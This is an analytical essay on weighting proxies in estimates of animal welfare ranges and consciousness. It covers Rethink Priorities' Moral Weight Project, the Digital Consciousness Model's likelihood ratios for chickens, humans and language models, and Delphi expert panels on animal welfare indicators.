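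Rethink Priorities called the estimates placeholders, and its conclusions are less precise than the medians suggest. Assuming hedonism and that the animals are sentient, it was 70 per cent confident that none of the farmed vertebrates has more than twice the welfare range of any other. It suspected that carp and salmon scored low largely because researchers had studied them less.

The project became a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), which describes its results as tentative. According to Fischer, in *New Open Access Book*, the basic methodology is unchanged. The models and their probabilities did change. A commenter on *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* (2024), a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the new probabilities as 60 per cent for a simple additive model, 30 per cent for a neurophysiological model and 10 per cent for an equality model. The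 team had left an equality model out of the earlier estimates because critics could accuse it of rigging the results in favour of animals.

The book's mean estimates are 0.44 for pigs, 0.40 for chickens and 0.24 for carp, compared with 0.484, 0.326 and 0.175 in Duffy's document. The chicken's range therefore rose from about two thirds of the pig's to about nine tenths. This is a big revision for a charity choosing between the two species, and the new probabilities for the models are probably part of the reason.

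### How far the ratio moves a score

Suppose the list has 20 high-confidence traits and 70 others, and species A has 12 of the high-confidence traits and 28 of the others. With equal weights, A scores 40/90, or 0.44. If each high-confidence trait counts five times as much as each of the others, A scores (5 × 12 + 28) / (5 × 20 + 70), or 0.52. As long as the high-confidence traits count at least as much as the others, A's score can't fall below 0.44 or rise above 0.60, because A has 60 per cent of the high-confidence traits and a smaller share of the others.

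Species B has 9 of the high-confidence traits and 35 of the others.

| Weight of a high-confidence trait | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

A overtakes B once a high-confidence trait counts about 2.3 times as much as another. Whether the right ratio is 2 or 3 therefore matters a lot to a charity that only wants to know which species has the larger range. It matters less to a charity that cares about the size of the difference, because the two species have fairly similar scores at every ratio in the table.

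The formula can affect the score much more than the weights do. With weights of five to one, A scores 0.52 in the simple model and 0.14 in the model that cubes the totals. Equal weights lower A's score in the simple model only to 0.44. Cubing also magnifies the proportional effect of the weights, since equal weights lower A's cubed score from 0.14 to 0.09.

Rethink Priorities says that it is not confident about the relative importance of its proxies. It suggests that the results might change significantly if, for example, it learned that having a self-concept is ten times as important as parental care. In a simple sum of 90 otherwise equal traits, giving one trait ten times the weight would raise A from 0.44 to 0.49 if A has the trait, and lower it to 0.40 if not. The five-to-one ratio has about the same effect. Changing the results completely would take several discoveries like this, or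 a more complex formula.

The project's models differ in which traits they emphasise, and some leave out social traits or those in which the team had low confidence. Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained*, a summary for animal advocates, notes that the exact numbers varied between models but the broad ranking of species did not. This is some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one choice of weights, but weaker evidence that it is correct, because the models mostly use the same judgments about which animals have which traits.

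### When equal weights are good enough

Psychologists had already found in the 1970s that weights often matter less than people expect. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes compared equal weights with weights fitted statistically to data. In one example, students' grades were predicted from several pieces of information about them. Predictions with equal weights had a correlation of 0.60 with the actual grades, compared with 0.57 for fitted weights tested on students whose data had not been used in the fitting. Fitted weights work best on the sample used to fit them, but if that sample is small, they partly reflect chance.

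Equal weights don't always predict as well as fitted ones. When the task was to tell psychosis from neurosis using scores on a personality test, fitted weights reached 0.46 and equal weights 0.34. But Howard Wainer argued in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976) that if the predictors all relate to the outcome in the same direction and are on comparable scales, replacing the best weights with equal ones usually reduces accuracy only slightly.

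The choice of weights matters much less if the proxies are correlated, because an animal that scores well on one group of proxies will then tend to score well on the others. For example, 20 of 90 proxies on the same scale might count five times as much as the rest. If the proxies are uncorrelated, the resulting totals have a correlation of 0.75 with equally weighted totals. If every pair of proxies has a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 0.99.

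The farm animal proxies are probably correlated, but the correlation may reflect how much scientists have studied each animal rather than which traits it has. An unknown trait scores zero, so a well-studied animal gets points on many traits at once. Pigs could outscore crayfish under almost any weights simply because more people have run experiments on pigs.

It is also unclear whether every proxy should raise the estimate. Most of the models treat cognitive traits as signs of a larger welfare range, but the undiluted-experience model treats them as signs of a smaller one. If experts disagree about whether a trait should raise or lower the estimate, giving it the same positive weight as the other proxies still assumes that it should raise the estimate.

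Even if both conditions held, a high correlation would not be enough for a charity, which needs to know how much larger one animal's range is than another's. Suppose one set of weights gives three species scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, but the top species has three times the range of the bottom one in the first set and only one and a half times in the second.

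Dawes could also compare his predictions with real grades, but there is no equivalent data for welfare ranges. Still, his results give some reason to think the choice of proxies deserves more attention than their exact weights.

### A formula without the weights

The author of *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, who runs a human welfare organisation, suggests that the models and weights made little difference to the final medians. According to the post, one can get close to them with a simple formula:

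Median welfare range ≈ share of behavioural proxies present × probability of sentience

An animal with 40 of 90 traits and a 90 per cent probability of sentience would get 0.40. A graph in the post shows that this formula's results are similar to the published medians.

If the formula works this well, a reader could reproduce the headline figures by counting traits, but part of the fit is almost guaranteed. The formula multiplies by the probability of sentience, which the published medians already include and whose median runs from 0.039 for silkworms to 0.973 for pigs. It will therefore get much of the ranking right even if its measure of the traits is poor. The median can also hide differences between models. Cubing pushes an animal's score down and the undiluted-experience model can push it up, so the median of the mixture may stay near the simple share even when the models disagree a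 lot.

The post's main objection is that the share doesn't measure intensity. A pig that shows anxiety-like behaviour gets the same score for it as a human, although the human's anxiety might be more intense. The author thinks that leaving out intensity favoured animals, as did assuming hedonism, giving little weight to neuron counts and choosing a team with no known sceptics about animals' moral weight. Different decisions might have made the medians between 5 and 500 times lower, though the author guessed some of the multipliers behind this range.

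Fischer replied that showing the decisions were friendly to animals doesn't show they were wrong. Before lowering the estimates, he would want a reason to think that neuron counts track the intensity of pain, or a principled way to discount behavioural proxies. Without a principled way, researchers would risk choosing a discount that reflects their biases. He did not address the formula directly.

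He also argued that giving neuron counts much more weight would change the results less than the critique implied. A commenter's calculation supports him, since it found that the neuron model would need about 81 per cent of the total weight to make the chicken estimate five times lower.

Fischer seems right that the critic has to defend a specific alternative. But the objection about intensity is serious, and better proxy weights would not answer it. A proxy's weight is the same for every species, so if pigs have the trait to a lesser degree than humans, the pig's score needs to change. Rethink Priorities accepts that scoring traits as present or absent is a limitation. It points out that one could measure how quickly animals manage reversal learning, but it sees no obvious way to put human and chicken parental care on one scale without a bias towards humans.

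### Grading evidence without a ratio

Jonathan Birch and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties in their 2021 review, which graded the evidence of sentience in octopuses, crabs and related animals by eight criteria. They were advising the British government on whether animal welfare law should cover these animals, so they did not need to compare a crab's welfare range with a pig's. Their criteria included nociceptors, brain regions that integrate information, and behaviour that trades off avoiding harm against other goals. They rated their confidence that each group of animals met each criterion, and counted only criteria met with high confidence towards the grade. Octopuses met seven and true crabs five.

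This amounts to giving the eight criteria equal weight and every other trait no weight. A crab that tends its wounds but has no known nociceptors gets as much credit as one that has nociceptors but ignores its wounds. Someone who thinks wound-tending is much better evidence might object, but the grades are broad, so a moderate change in the weights would often leave an animal's grade the same.

Rethink Priorities designed the Moral Weight Project to produce figures that charities could use to compare the cost-effectiveness of helping different species, so broad grades were not enough. A grade such as "strong evidence of sentience" can justify legal protection, but a charity can't multiply it by the number of hens in cages to estimate the benefit of helping them.

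### What a panel would have added and cost

Users of the simulation program set how much more the high-confidence proxies count, so they could have entered a panel's answer directly. The program could also have drawn one expert's ratio in each run, much as *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* suggests for full sets of weights. For species A, though, the simple score varies only between 0.47 and 0.55 for ratios from 2 to 10.

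A panel could have done more by weighting each proxy separately and giving reasons. Its experts might have disagreed about which traits belong in the high-confidence group, or whether some cognitive traits should count in the other direction. Sceptics could have taken part without joining the project for 20 months. Fischer has said that he is "not above motivated reasoning", having spent much of the previous 12 years on animal issues.

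The team had other people check its judgments about the animals. One check found that bees had a "lean yes" for transitive inference (concluding that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C) while pigs had a "lean no". Reviewers had held the two species to different standards, so the team changed the pigs' judgment to "lean yes". Outside reviewers also checked 15 per cent of the traits for each species. According to *The Welfare Range Table*, they changed a handful of unknowns to "lean yes" but never changed a yes to a no or a no to a yes. Nobody can check a weight by rereading the studies, so there is good reason to want more than one team's opinion of it.

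A Delphi panel would have added a modest amount of time compared with the literature review. The review involved 990 searches, one for each of 90 proxies in each of 11 species. The team aimed to spend an hour on each search and often spent two or three, so the review probably took between 1,000 and 3,000 hours. If 15 experts spent five minutes on each proxy in the first round and two minutes in each of two later rounds, each expert would need 13.5 hours. The panel would take about 200 hours in total, plus the facilitator's time.

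Thirteen and a half hours is still a lot to ask of busy academics, and many might drop out or answer carelessly. A shorter questionnaire could ask them to sort the proxies into two groups and choose a ratio. It could also ask how plausible they find each of the nine models. This would add only nine questions, and the answers might affect the estimates more than the ratio does.

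## The Digital Consciousness Model: weights as likelihood ratios

An expert who says that one proxy should count five times as much as another, as Rethink Priorities decided for its high-confidence proxies, could mean that it should have five times the weight in an average. This is an importance weight, like all the weights in the earlier examples. She could instead mean that learning whether an animal has the trait should change our minds much more. The usual measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

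Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) used likelihood ratios in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* to estimate the probability that AI systems, chickens and humans are conscious. They had to solve several problems that a panel would also face if it expressed proxy weights as likelihood ratios.

### Two proxies that one weight cannot describe

Suppose the hypothesis is that a species is sentient, and researchers look for two traits. One is tending wounds. The other is choosing food that contains a painkiller, when injured, over food the animal normally prefers. An expert thinks that 90 per cent of sentient species tend their wounds, but so do 60 per cent of species that are not sentient, because a simple reflex could produce the behaviour. She thinks that only 30 per cent of sentient species would choose the painkiller, along with 3 per cent of the others. (All four figures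 are invented.)

If a species tends its wounds, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. For the painkiller, the ratio is 0.3/0.03, or 10, if the species chooses it and 0.7/0.97, or about 0.72, if it doesn't.

These ratios multiply the odds, which are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. Someone who starts at a probability of 50 per cent has odds of 1, so the ratios have the following effects.

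| | Ratio if present | New probability | Ratio if absent | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tends wounds | 1.5 | 60% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Chooses painkiller | 10 | 91% | 0.72 | 42% |

Choosing the painkiller is much stronger evidence for sentience than tending wounds, while failing to tend wounds is much stronger evidence against sentience than ignoring the painkiller. A single weight per proxy cannot express both facts. Two experts who agree on all four percentages could also give different weights because one was thinking about the proxy's presence and the other about its absence.

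One weight per proxy is enough to rank species in the special case where researchers know whether every species has each trait. The ranking then depends only on how much the odds differ between having a trait and lacking it. Tending wounds rather than not tending them multiplies the odds by 1.5/0.25, or 6. Choosing the painkiller rather than ignoring it multiplies them by about 14. Weights proportional to the logarithms of these numbers, about 41 and 59 points out of 100, will put the species in the right order.

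This stops working when traits are unknown. If nobody has tested a species for a trait, and the lack of a test isn't itself evidence, the odds should stay the same. A species that ignores the painkiller and whose wound-tending is unknown ends with odds of 0.72. One that doesn't tend its wounds and has never had the painkiller test ends with odds of 0.25. An average that scores both absent and unknown traits as zero gives the two species the same score. Shiller and colleagues leave the odds unchanged where they have no data.

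Unlike importance weights, likelihood ratios can also show that all the evidence is weak. If an expert sets every ratio close to 1, the estimate will barely move from the prior.

### Stances, features and indicators

The Digital Consciousness Model, which Shiller and colleagues published in January 2026, concerns consciousness, meaning any subjective experience. This is broader than sentience, since a being might have experiences that feel neither good nor bad.

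The model has three main layers. The top layer contains 13 stances on what counts as evidence of consciousness. Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, on which a mind is conscious when it makes some of its information widely available to its specialised parts. Others are informal, such as the view that we should look for similarity to living organisms. The middle layer divides 20 features, including selective attention, intelligence and having a body, into about 70 subfeatures. The bottom layer contains 206 more specific properties, such as being made of carbon compounds or being capable of reversal learning. Shiller and colleagues call these properties indicators, but they are proxies in the sense used here.

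The calculation starts with a prior, the probability that a system is conscious before considering any evidence, which is one sixth for every system. Each indicator then raises or lowers the probability that the system has some feature, and the features raise or lower the probability that it is conscious. How much a feature matters depends on the stance. For example, having a self-model is overwhelming support for consciousness if consciousness consists in representing one's own mental states, but it isn't part of the global workspace stance at all. The computer does the calculation separately for each of the 13 stances and then averages the results, giving more plausible stances more weight.

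### Who judged the strength of the evidence

After a literature review and consultations with specialists, Shiller and colleagues set the strength of each link themselves on two nine-point scales. Support is how much more common a feature is among conscious systems than among others, and demandingness is how rare it is among non-conscious systems. Both scales run from overwhelmingly negative through neutral to overwhelmingly positive, and the four positive steps stand for ratios of 1.5, 3, 8 and 50.

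Having two scales lets them describe both proxies in the earlier example. After some adjustments, pairs of labels produce likelihood ratios like these:

| Support | Demandingness | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Overwhelmingly demanding | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Strong | Strongly demanding | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| Overwhelming | Neutral | 2 | 0.04 |
| Strong | Strongly undemanding | 1.1 | 0.14 |

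The top row is close to the painkiller test. Wound-tending best matches the combination of "strong support" and "weakly undemanding", which gives likelihood ratios of about 1.5 and 0.19 under the published procedure. The model gives complexity the same two ratings under global workspace theory.

The labels could easily mislead a panel, though. In the table, "weak" support for an overwhelmingly demanding feature gives a higher ratio than "strong" support for a strongly demanding one. This is partly because Shiller and colleagues multiply the support for demanding features by up to eight, on the intuition that rare features should count for more. "Overwhelming" support nominally means a ratio of 50, but the ratio falls to 2 when demandingness is neutral. Neutral means that half of all non-conscious systems have the feature, so its presence could at most double the odds of consciousness, even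 if every conscious system had it.

Asking experts for two percentages avoids these problems. Any two percentages other than 0 and 100 give a consistent pair of ratios, and the expert doesn't have to guess what number "strong" will become. An answer of 0 or 100 needs a follow-up question, because it can let a single observation settle the question.

The surveyed experts answered other questions. Sixteen estimated the probability that large language models from 2024, such as GPT-4, had various indicators, but only six covered the whole list. Two experts did the same for chickens. Shiller and colleagues filled in the answers for humans and for ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that followed a fixed script. In a separate pilot survey, 13 consciousness experts rated the plausibility of each stance from 0 to 10.

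Neither survey included questions about how strongly an indicator supports a feature or a feature supports consciousness. Shiller and colleagues also don't mention returning a summary to the experts or inviting them to revise their answers. One team therefore set the equivalent of the proxy weights, as in the Moral Weight Project, although this team made many more distinctions than a single five-to-one ratio allows.

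The model also used averages of the experts' answers, which would hide any disagreement between the two chicken experts. Using a single expert's answers throughout each run, as the 2023 proposal does with panellists' weights, would show any such disagreement.

### How much the strengths matter

Shiller and colleagues reran the model for 11 of the stances with fewer categories. They treated overwhelming links as strong and moderate links as weak, which left five points on each scale. The systems stayed in roughly the same order, but under global workspace theory, the probability of consciousness fell from about 0.80 to about 0.4 for humans and from about 0.57 to 0.3 for chickens.

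The weights matter much more here than they did for species A's average score in the earlier example, because likelihood ratios multiply. Ten independent proxies with ratios of 1.5 multiply the odds by about 58, while ten with ratios of 3 multiply them by about 59,000. A Delphi panel that moved experts from one ratio to the other would change the conclusion, so it is more important here that they move for good reasons.

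### What the model found

The model's median probabilities, starting from one sixth, were as follows.

| | Stances weighted equally | Stances weighted by plausibility | Range across stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Chickens | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.20 to 0.82 |
| 2024 language models | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.57 |
| ELIZA | 0.006 | 0.006 | Up to 0.03 |

The evidence therefore counted strongly in favour of consciousness in chickens. It counted against consciousness in the language models, but much less decisively than in ELIZA. Shiller and colleagues report overall likelihood ratios of 28 for humans, 4.6 for chickens, 0.43 for the language models and 0.05 for ELIZA. However, the fall in ELIZA's probability of consciousness from one sixth to 0.006 implies a ratio of about 0.03.

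For chickens, the choice of stance affects the result far more than any small adjustment to a link. The lowest figure comes from the theory that consciousness requires thoughts about one's own mental states, and the highest from the view that it depends on controlling a body to pursue goals. Language models get their highest figure from the stance that emphasises cognitive complexity. *The Economist* used the Digital Consciousness Model in August 2026 with newer data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version.

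Shiller and colleagues cannot check these probabilities against the truth, but they can check whether the results for familiar cases are sensible. A model that gave ELIZA a higher probability of being conscious than a human would be flawed. The same check is useful for a panel's likelihood ratios, but it is weak, because many different sets of ratios would put humans above a simple chatbot and still give different results for chickens.

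### Objections to the prior

The most obvious objection is that the prior of one sixth is arbitrary. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 5 raises a probability of one sixth to one half, but raises one of 1 in 100 to just under 5 per cent. Shiller and colleagues agree that the results depend heavily on the prior, and say they chose one sixth partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see. They don't endorse the resulting figures of 8 per cent for language models and about 50 per cent for chickens.

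Using the same prior for everything also leaves out what we already know. Humans know by introspection that they are conscious, but the model treats them as an unfamiliar species about which we know only the indicators. This partly explains why the figure for humans is surprisingly low, at 0.85. With a prior of one half, it rises to 0.95.

Shiller and colleagues are more confident in the direction and strength of the evidence than in the final probabilities. When they tried other priors, the direction of the evidence almost never changed, and the systems stayed in the same order as long as they all had the same prior. This is a good reason to ask a panel for likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own priors.

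However, when there are several theories, the overall strength of the evidence isn't entirely independent of the prior. Suppose one theory gives a likelihood ratio of 10, another gives 0.1, and both get equal weight. With a prior of one half, the theories give probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09, which average one half, so the evidence seems to have no effect. With a prior of one sixth, they give 0.67 and 0.02. The average is 0.34, about double the prior, so the same evidence seems to favour consciousness. A similar effect may occur in the model, where a rise from one sixth to 0.85 for humans implies a ratio of 28, but a rise from one half to 0.95 implies only 19. A panel whose members hold different theories should therefore report a ratio for each theory, as well as any combined figure.

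### Objections to the weights of the stances

The experts disagreed a great deal about the stances. Three of the 13 experts gave the biological stance 9 out of 10 for plausibility, and two gave it 0. Yet weighting the stances by their average ratings made almost no difference to the results, because averaging produced fairly equal weights. They run from about 3 per cent for the theory that consciousness involves electromagnetic fields to about 11 per cent for the view that we should look for similarity to human information processing. If all 13 stances counted equally, each would get just under 8 per cent.

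The near-identical results are therefore weak evidence that the weights don't matter. One expert's ratings would give the biological stance a quarter of the total weight, while another's would give it none. Using one expert's ratings at a time would probably leave the average about the same but show a wider spread.

A 0-to-10 scale may also overstate the plausibility of theories that experts think are almost certainly false. An expert who gives a theory one chance in a million has to choose between 0 and 1, and 1 is far too high. Five of the 13 experts gave the electromagnetic theory 0, but it still receives 3 per cent of the weight because others gave it up to 5. A logarithmic scale would let experts distinguish between one chance in ten and one in a million, but that would not help much if they have no good way to tell which is right.

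The average also assumes the list of theories is complete. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that the right theory may be one nobody has thought of. They considered adding an unknown theory but didn't know how plausible to make it or what it would imply about chickens. Someone who thinks all 13 stances are poor guides to consciousness should stay closer to their prior than the model does. Adding a stance on which every feature is only weak evidence could represent this view.

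A panel on animal sentience would also face these problems. An expert who gives nociceptors a ratio of 1.2 might be stating her view of nociceptors, or she might be compromising between two theories of consciousness because she can't choose one. Asking for a separate ratio under each theory would take longer, but the answers would be easier to interpret and dispute.

### Proxies that overlap

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the proxies are independent given the hypothesis. This means that once we know whether a species is sentient, learning that it has one trait doesn't change the probability that it has another. Many proxies fail this condition because they reflect the same underlying capacity.

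Suppose researchers offer the painkiller in food and then in water. Each test has a ratio of 10, and a species passes both. If the starting probability is one sixth, multiplying the odds by 10 twice raises it to 95 per cent. But if every species that passes one test also passes the other, the second test adds no evidence, and the probability should be 67 per cent. Shiller and colleagues compare this mistake to Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a story in his newspaper and buys another copy to check it.

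The overlap is usually partial. Among species that chose the food, perhaps 90 per cent of the sentient ones and 60 per cent of the others would also choose the water. The second test then has a ratio of 1.5, the two together have a ratio of 15, and the probability is 75 per cent. To account for the overlap, a facilitator has to ask about the second test on the assumption that the species has passed the first.

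Importance weights can also double-count. Schukraft's 2020 essay for Rethink Priorities gives the example of measuring general intelligence by neurons in the cortex, brain size relative to body size, tool use and the ability to monitor one's own uncertainty. If each of these proxies gets the same weight as the only proxy for another capacity, intelligence counts four times. To avoid this, a panel can decide how many points intelligence deserves and divide them among the four. With likelihood ratios, the panel has to ask the conditional question instead, because four pieces of evidence that overlap only partly should still count for more than one.

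The model's middle layers limit the problem. Shiller and colleagues imagine a system that has taken 20 tests of grammar and 2 tests of meaning. If all 22 counted separately, the grammar tests would far outweigh the meaning tests. In the model, the 20 tests can only show that the system is good at grammar, which is then one piece of evidence about its linguistic ability. Similarly, a feature with moderate support and moderate demandingness multiplies the odds of consciousness by 2.4. Fifty indicators of that feature can make us surer that a system has it, but together they can't raise the odds by more than that.

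The features themselves can still overlap. Intelligence, flexibility and learning ability are separate features in the model, but an animal that has one will often have the others. If three features each had a ratio of 2.4, the model would multiply the odds by nearly 14, when the right figure would be 2.4 if all three described the same capacity. Shiller and colleagues accept that assuming independence is unrealistic and say they did it to keep the calculation manageable. Estimating the correlations would also have required many more judgments.

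### Traits that matter only together

Sometimes a trait matters only in the presence of another. Honey bees and cows both care for their young. Schukraft suggests that if cows have a greater capacity for rational choice, this care might raise their moral status more than it raises that of bees, because purely instinctive care may count for less than care given freely.

The strength of one piece of evidence can also depend on another. Parental care might have a likelihood ratio of 4 in a species that adjusts its care to circumstances and 1 in a species that follows a fixed routine. An expert who has to give one figure might choose 2, which would be wrong for both species. Importance weights have the same limitation.

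On some theories of consciousness, two features are both necessary, so a system with only one of them can't be conscious. But in the model, each feature contributes separately, so strong evidence from one can partly make up for the lack of the other.

The facilitator couldn't ask the panel about every combination, because a list of 90 proxies contains 4,005 pairs even without counting groups of three. They would have to sort the proxies into groups that seem to reflect the same capacity, then ask only about combinations they have a specific reason to think matter. An open-ended first round would be a sensible way to find these combinations.

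### From whether to how much

The Digital Consciousness Model treats consciousness as either present or absent. With only two hypotheses to compare, each proxy has one likelihood ratio for when the proxy is present and one for when it is absent. A welfare range could have any size, so a proxy's likelihood ratios would depend on which two sizes are being compared.

Suppose a hen's welfare range is either a tenth of a pig's, half of it or equal to it, and we think each is equally likely. An expert estimates how probable it is that hens would show judgment bias in each case. (The figures are again invented.)

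| Hen's range compared with a pig's | Probability of showing judgment bias | New probability if hens show it | New probability if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 15% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 38% | 29% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 46% | 24% |

The average estimate of the hen's range rises from 0.53 to 0.67 of the pig's if hens show judgment bias, and falls to 0.43 if they don't. The result helps to distinguish a range equal to the pig's from one a tenth as large, with a likelihood ratio of 3. It hardly helps to distinguish an equal range from one half as large, since the ratio is only 1.2. A charity choosing between pigs and hens may care most about this second comparison.

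An excellent proxy for sentience can be useless for estimating the size of a sentient species' welfare range. Suppose 90 per cent of sentient species have a trait, whatever the size of their range, and hardly any non-sentient species do. Finding the trait is then strong evidence that a species is sentient, but the likelihood ratio between any two sizes of range is 0.9/0.9, or 1.

The model's probability of 0.49 that chickens are conscious doesn't mean that they have 49 per cent of the human welfare range. If they are conscious, their range might be a small fraction of a human's or larger than a human's.

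It is also much harder to give likelihood ratios for the size of a welfare range than for consciousness. An expert estimating how common a trait is among conscious beings can at least start with humans, and can use simple machines as examples of things that almost certainly aren't conscious. But there are no agreed examples of animals with half a human's welfare range. She might fall back on how complex the animals seem, and her ratios would then just restate her existing opinion about complexity.

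Importance weights may be the right tool if a trait helps make up the welfare range and isn't just evidence of it. For instance, an animal that dreads future pain might be able to feel worse than one that feels only its present pain. If so, the panel should estimate how much dread adds to the range, which is a separate question from how common dread is among animals with large ranges. Some traits could both help make up the range and be evidence of it, and an expert can't express both in one number.

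### Two questions for a panel

A facilitator should choose the calculation before writing the question, because an answer to one question can't stand in for an answer to the other. If the plan is to calculate a weighted average, the item could read:

> We will estimate each species' welfare range as a weighted average of its scores on the ten proxies below. Please divide 100 points among the proxies. If you give one proxy twice as many points as another, the same difference in score will change our estimate twice as much. What is your main reason for the points you gave to judgment bias?

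If the plan is to update on evidence, the panel needs a question about how often the trait would occur under different hypotheses:

> Imagine 100 species whose welfare range is about the same as a pig's, and another 100 whose range is about a tenth of a pig's. How many in each group would you expect to show judgment bias if researchers tested them properly? Please give two numbers and your main reason for the difference.

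Answers of 60 and 20 give judgment bias a likelihood ratio of 3 if a species shows it and 0.5 if it doesn't.

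## Delphi panels on animal welfare indicators

Animal welfare researchers have used the Delphi method for animals as different as dairy cattle, crocodiles and parrots, but they don't appear to have put either question to a panel. Most of their panels choose or rank indicators of present welfare, or problems that reduce it, within one species or a few similar ones. Four of these studies suggest what a panel on proxy weights could expect.

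### A ranking that a workshop rewrote

Rioja-Lang, Connor and colleagues (2020), in *Prioritization of Farm Animal Welfare Issues Using Expert Consensus*, set out to identify the British farm animal welfare problems that most needed research. They contacted well-known experts and asked them to recommend others, a method called snowball sampling. They recruited 58 experts with at least three years' experience: 15 on pigs, 12 on poultry, 16 on cattle, and 15 on sheep and goats. Between 75 and 93 per cent of each group answered each of the two online questionnaires.

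In the first round, each group scored 72 to 81 problems taken from the literature. The experts used scales from 1 to 6 to rate how severe each problem was, how long it affected an animal and how many animals it affected. Problems that averaged at least 3 on any scale went into the next round, and up to 35 of the 80 pig problems remained on each scale's list.

In the second questionnaire, the experts saw the ranked lists and, instead of giving new scores, said whether they agreed with each problem's position or would move it up or down. Rioja-Lang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Agreement was low, with kappa ranging from 0.16 for the prevalence of cattle problems to 0.34 for the duration of sheep and goat problems.

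The experts settled the rankings in person at a two-day workshop, where they were no longer anonymous. Of the 21 who came, nine specialised in farm animals, or about two for each of the four groups. The others worked on animal welfare more generally.

The workshop changed some of the rankings greatly. In the first round, pain from management procedures ranked 18th for prevalence among pig problems, but the workshop ranked it first. The first round's top problem, too little use of anti-inflammatory painkillers, disappeared from the prevalence list. The workshop also merged related problems, so the item about pain may have absorbed the one about painkillers. A reader can't tell how much of the change came from merging and how much from people changing their minds.

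Poultry experts had disagreed sharply about the consequences of breeding decisions, such as birds that grow too fast. The mean score for prevalence was 4.67 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the standard deviation was 2.22, close to the largest possible with that mean, so some experts must have answered near 6 and others near 1. The poultry list covered laying hens, broilers, turkeys and ducks, so the experts may have been thinking of different birds. Workshop participants ranked this problem first on both of their poultry lists. Rioja-Lang and colleagues report that the experts had more confidence in the workshop's rankings, but that doesn't show the rankings were more accurate.

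### Yes or no on three criteria

The next panel judged indicators for laboratory macaques. For *The identification of effective welfare indicators for laboratory-housed macaques*, Truelove, Martin and colleagues (2020) invited 477 people, whom they found through the scientific literature, their own contacts and snowball sampling. They received 111 usable responses in the first round and 39 in the second, a drop of 65 per cent, when they had expected about 30 per cent.

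The questionnaire listed 115 indicators: 54 animal-based, such as appetite and self-harm, and 61 environment-based, such as cage size and room temperature. The experts imagined a half-day visit to a laboratory with about 500 macaques. For each indicator, they said whether it was valid (it reflects welfare), reliable (different observers would get the same result) and feasible (an assessor could measure it with the time and resources available). They could also answer "undecided", which counted as a no.

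In the second round, each expert could change their answers after seeing them beside the group's percentages. An indicator passed if at least 70 per cent of the panel said yes on all three criteria. The panel passed 44 of the 61 environment-based indicators but only 12 of the 54 animal-based ones, for a total of 56.

The experts also chose the ten most important indicators of each kind. In the first round, they ranked a macaque's activity level eighth among the animal-based indicators. In the second, it failed on validity, reliability and feasibility but still ranked about sixth for importance. Truelove and colleagues had given no guidance on what made an indicator important, and the experts evidently judged importance by something other than those three criteria. A facilitator who asked how "important" a proxy is could get answers that are just as hard to interpret.

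Other changes between the rounds are hard to interpret because the question changed. Self-harm came first among the animal-based indicators in both rounds, with 60 per cent agreement in the first and 95 per cent in the second. The first figure is the share of experts who picked self-harm when choosing ten indicators from a long list. The second is the share who accepted its position in a ranking they had been shown, which is much easier than producing the same ranking independently.

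Truelove and colleagues had also set a target of 70 per cent overall agreement. The panel reached consensus on 67.5 per cent of its 345 judgments (three for each indicator). The researchers decided this was close enough, partly because they expected too few people to answer a third questionnaire. They describe the small changes between rounds as a movement towards agreement, but their own measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.19 to 0.14.

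*Selection of Animal Welfare Indicators for Primates in Rescue Centres* used the same three criteria for white-fronted capuchins, with "practicality" in place of feasibility. The researchers found experts through their contacts in wildlife rescue and by searching online for rescue centres where the species lives. They sent the first questionnaire to 82 people, and 42 answered. Of the 23 who completed the second round, 14 were vets and 22 worked in Colombia.

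This panel had more influence over which indicators it judged. The researchers began with 39 indicators for a detailed audit, and the first round removed 10 that fell short of 70 per cent on the three criteria. The experts suggested 23 new ones, so the second questionnaire contained 52. Animal-based indicators made up 24 of those 52 but only 8 of the 28 that passed, a result similar to the macaque panel's.

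The capuchin experts also judged indicators for a second purpose, a quick check during a keeper's daily rounds. They rejected signs of pain for the audit, although the imagined assessor had eight hours and veterinary equipment and could restrain the animals. But they accepted signs of pain for the daily check and ranked them among the three most important indicators. Pain presumably matters as much to a capuchin in both cases, so the panel must have been judging how useful the indicator was for each purpose.

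### Discussing only the disputed scores

In *Prevalent and Severe Conditions That Compromise the Welfare of Shelter Dogs*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) recruited 14 experts through their own network: ten vets, three animal welfare experts and a dog trainer. All 14 answered both rounds, which is a good response rate, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that relying on their network may have excluded people with other views.

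The experts scored 58 conditions in Taiwan's public shelters, such as wet floors and barking noise, from 0 to 5 for prevalence, severity and duration. Those who weren't vets skipped most of the diseases. A 3 for prevalence meant that the condition affected 40 to 60 per cent of dogs, and a 3 for duration meant that it lasted three to six months. The severity scale was less definite, running from no impact to the most severe impact on how a dog feels.

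Chen and colleagues then divided the experts into two groups of seven, which each met online for about three hours. A group discussed a score only if its standard deviation within that group was at least 1.25. One group had 59 scores to discuss and the other had 73, so they had about three minutes for each. Afterwards, everyone received the minutes of both meetings and could revise their scores.

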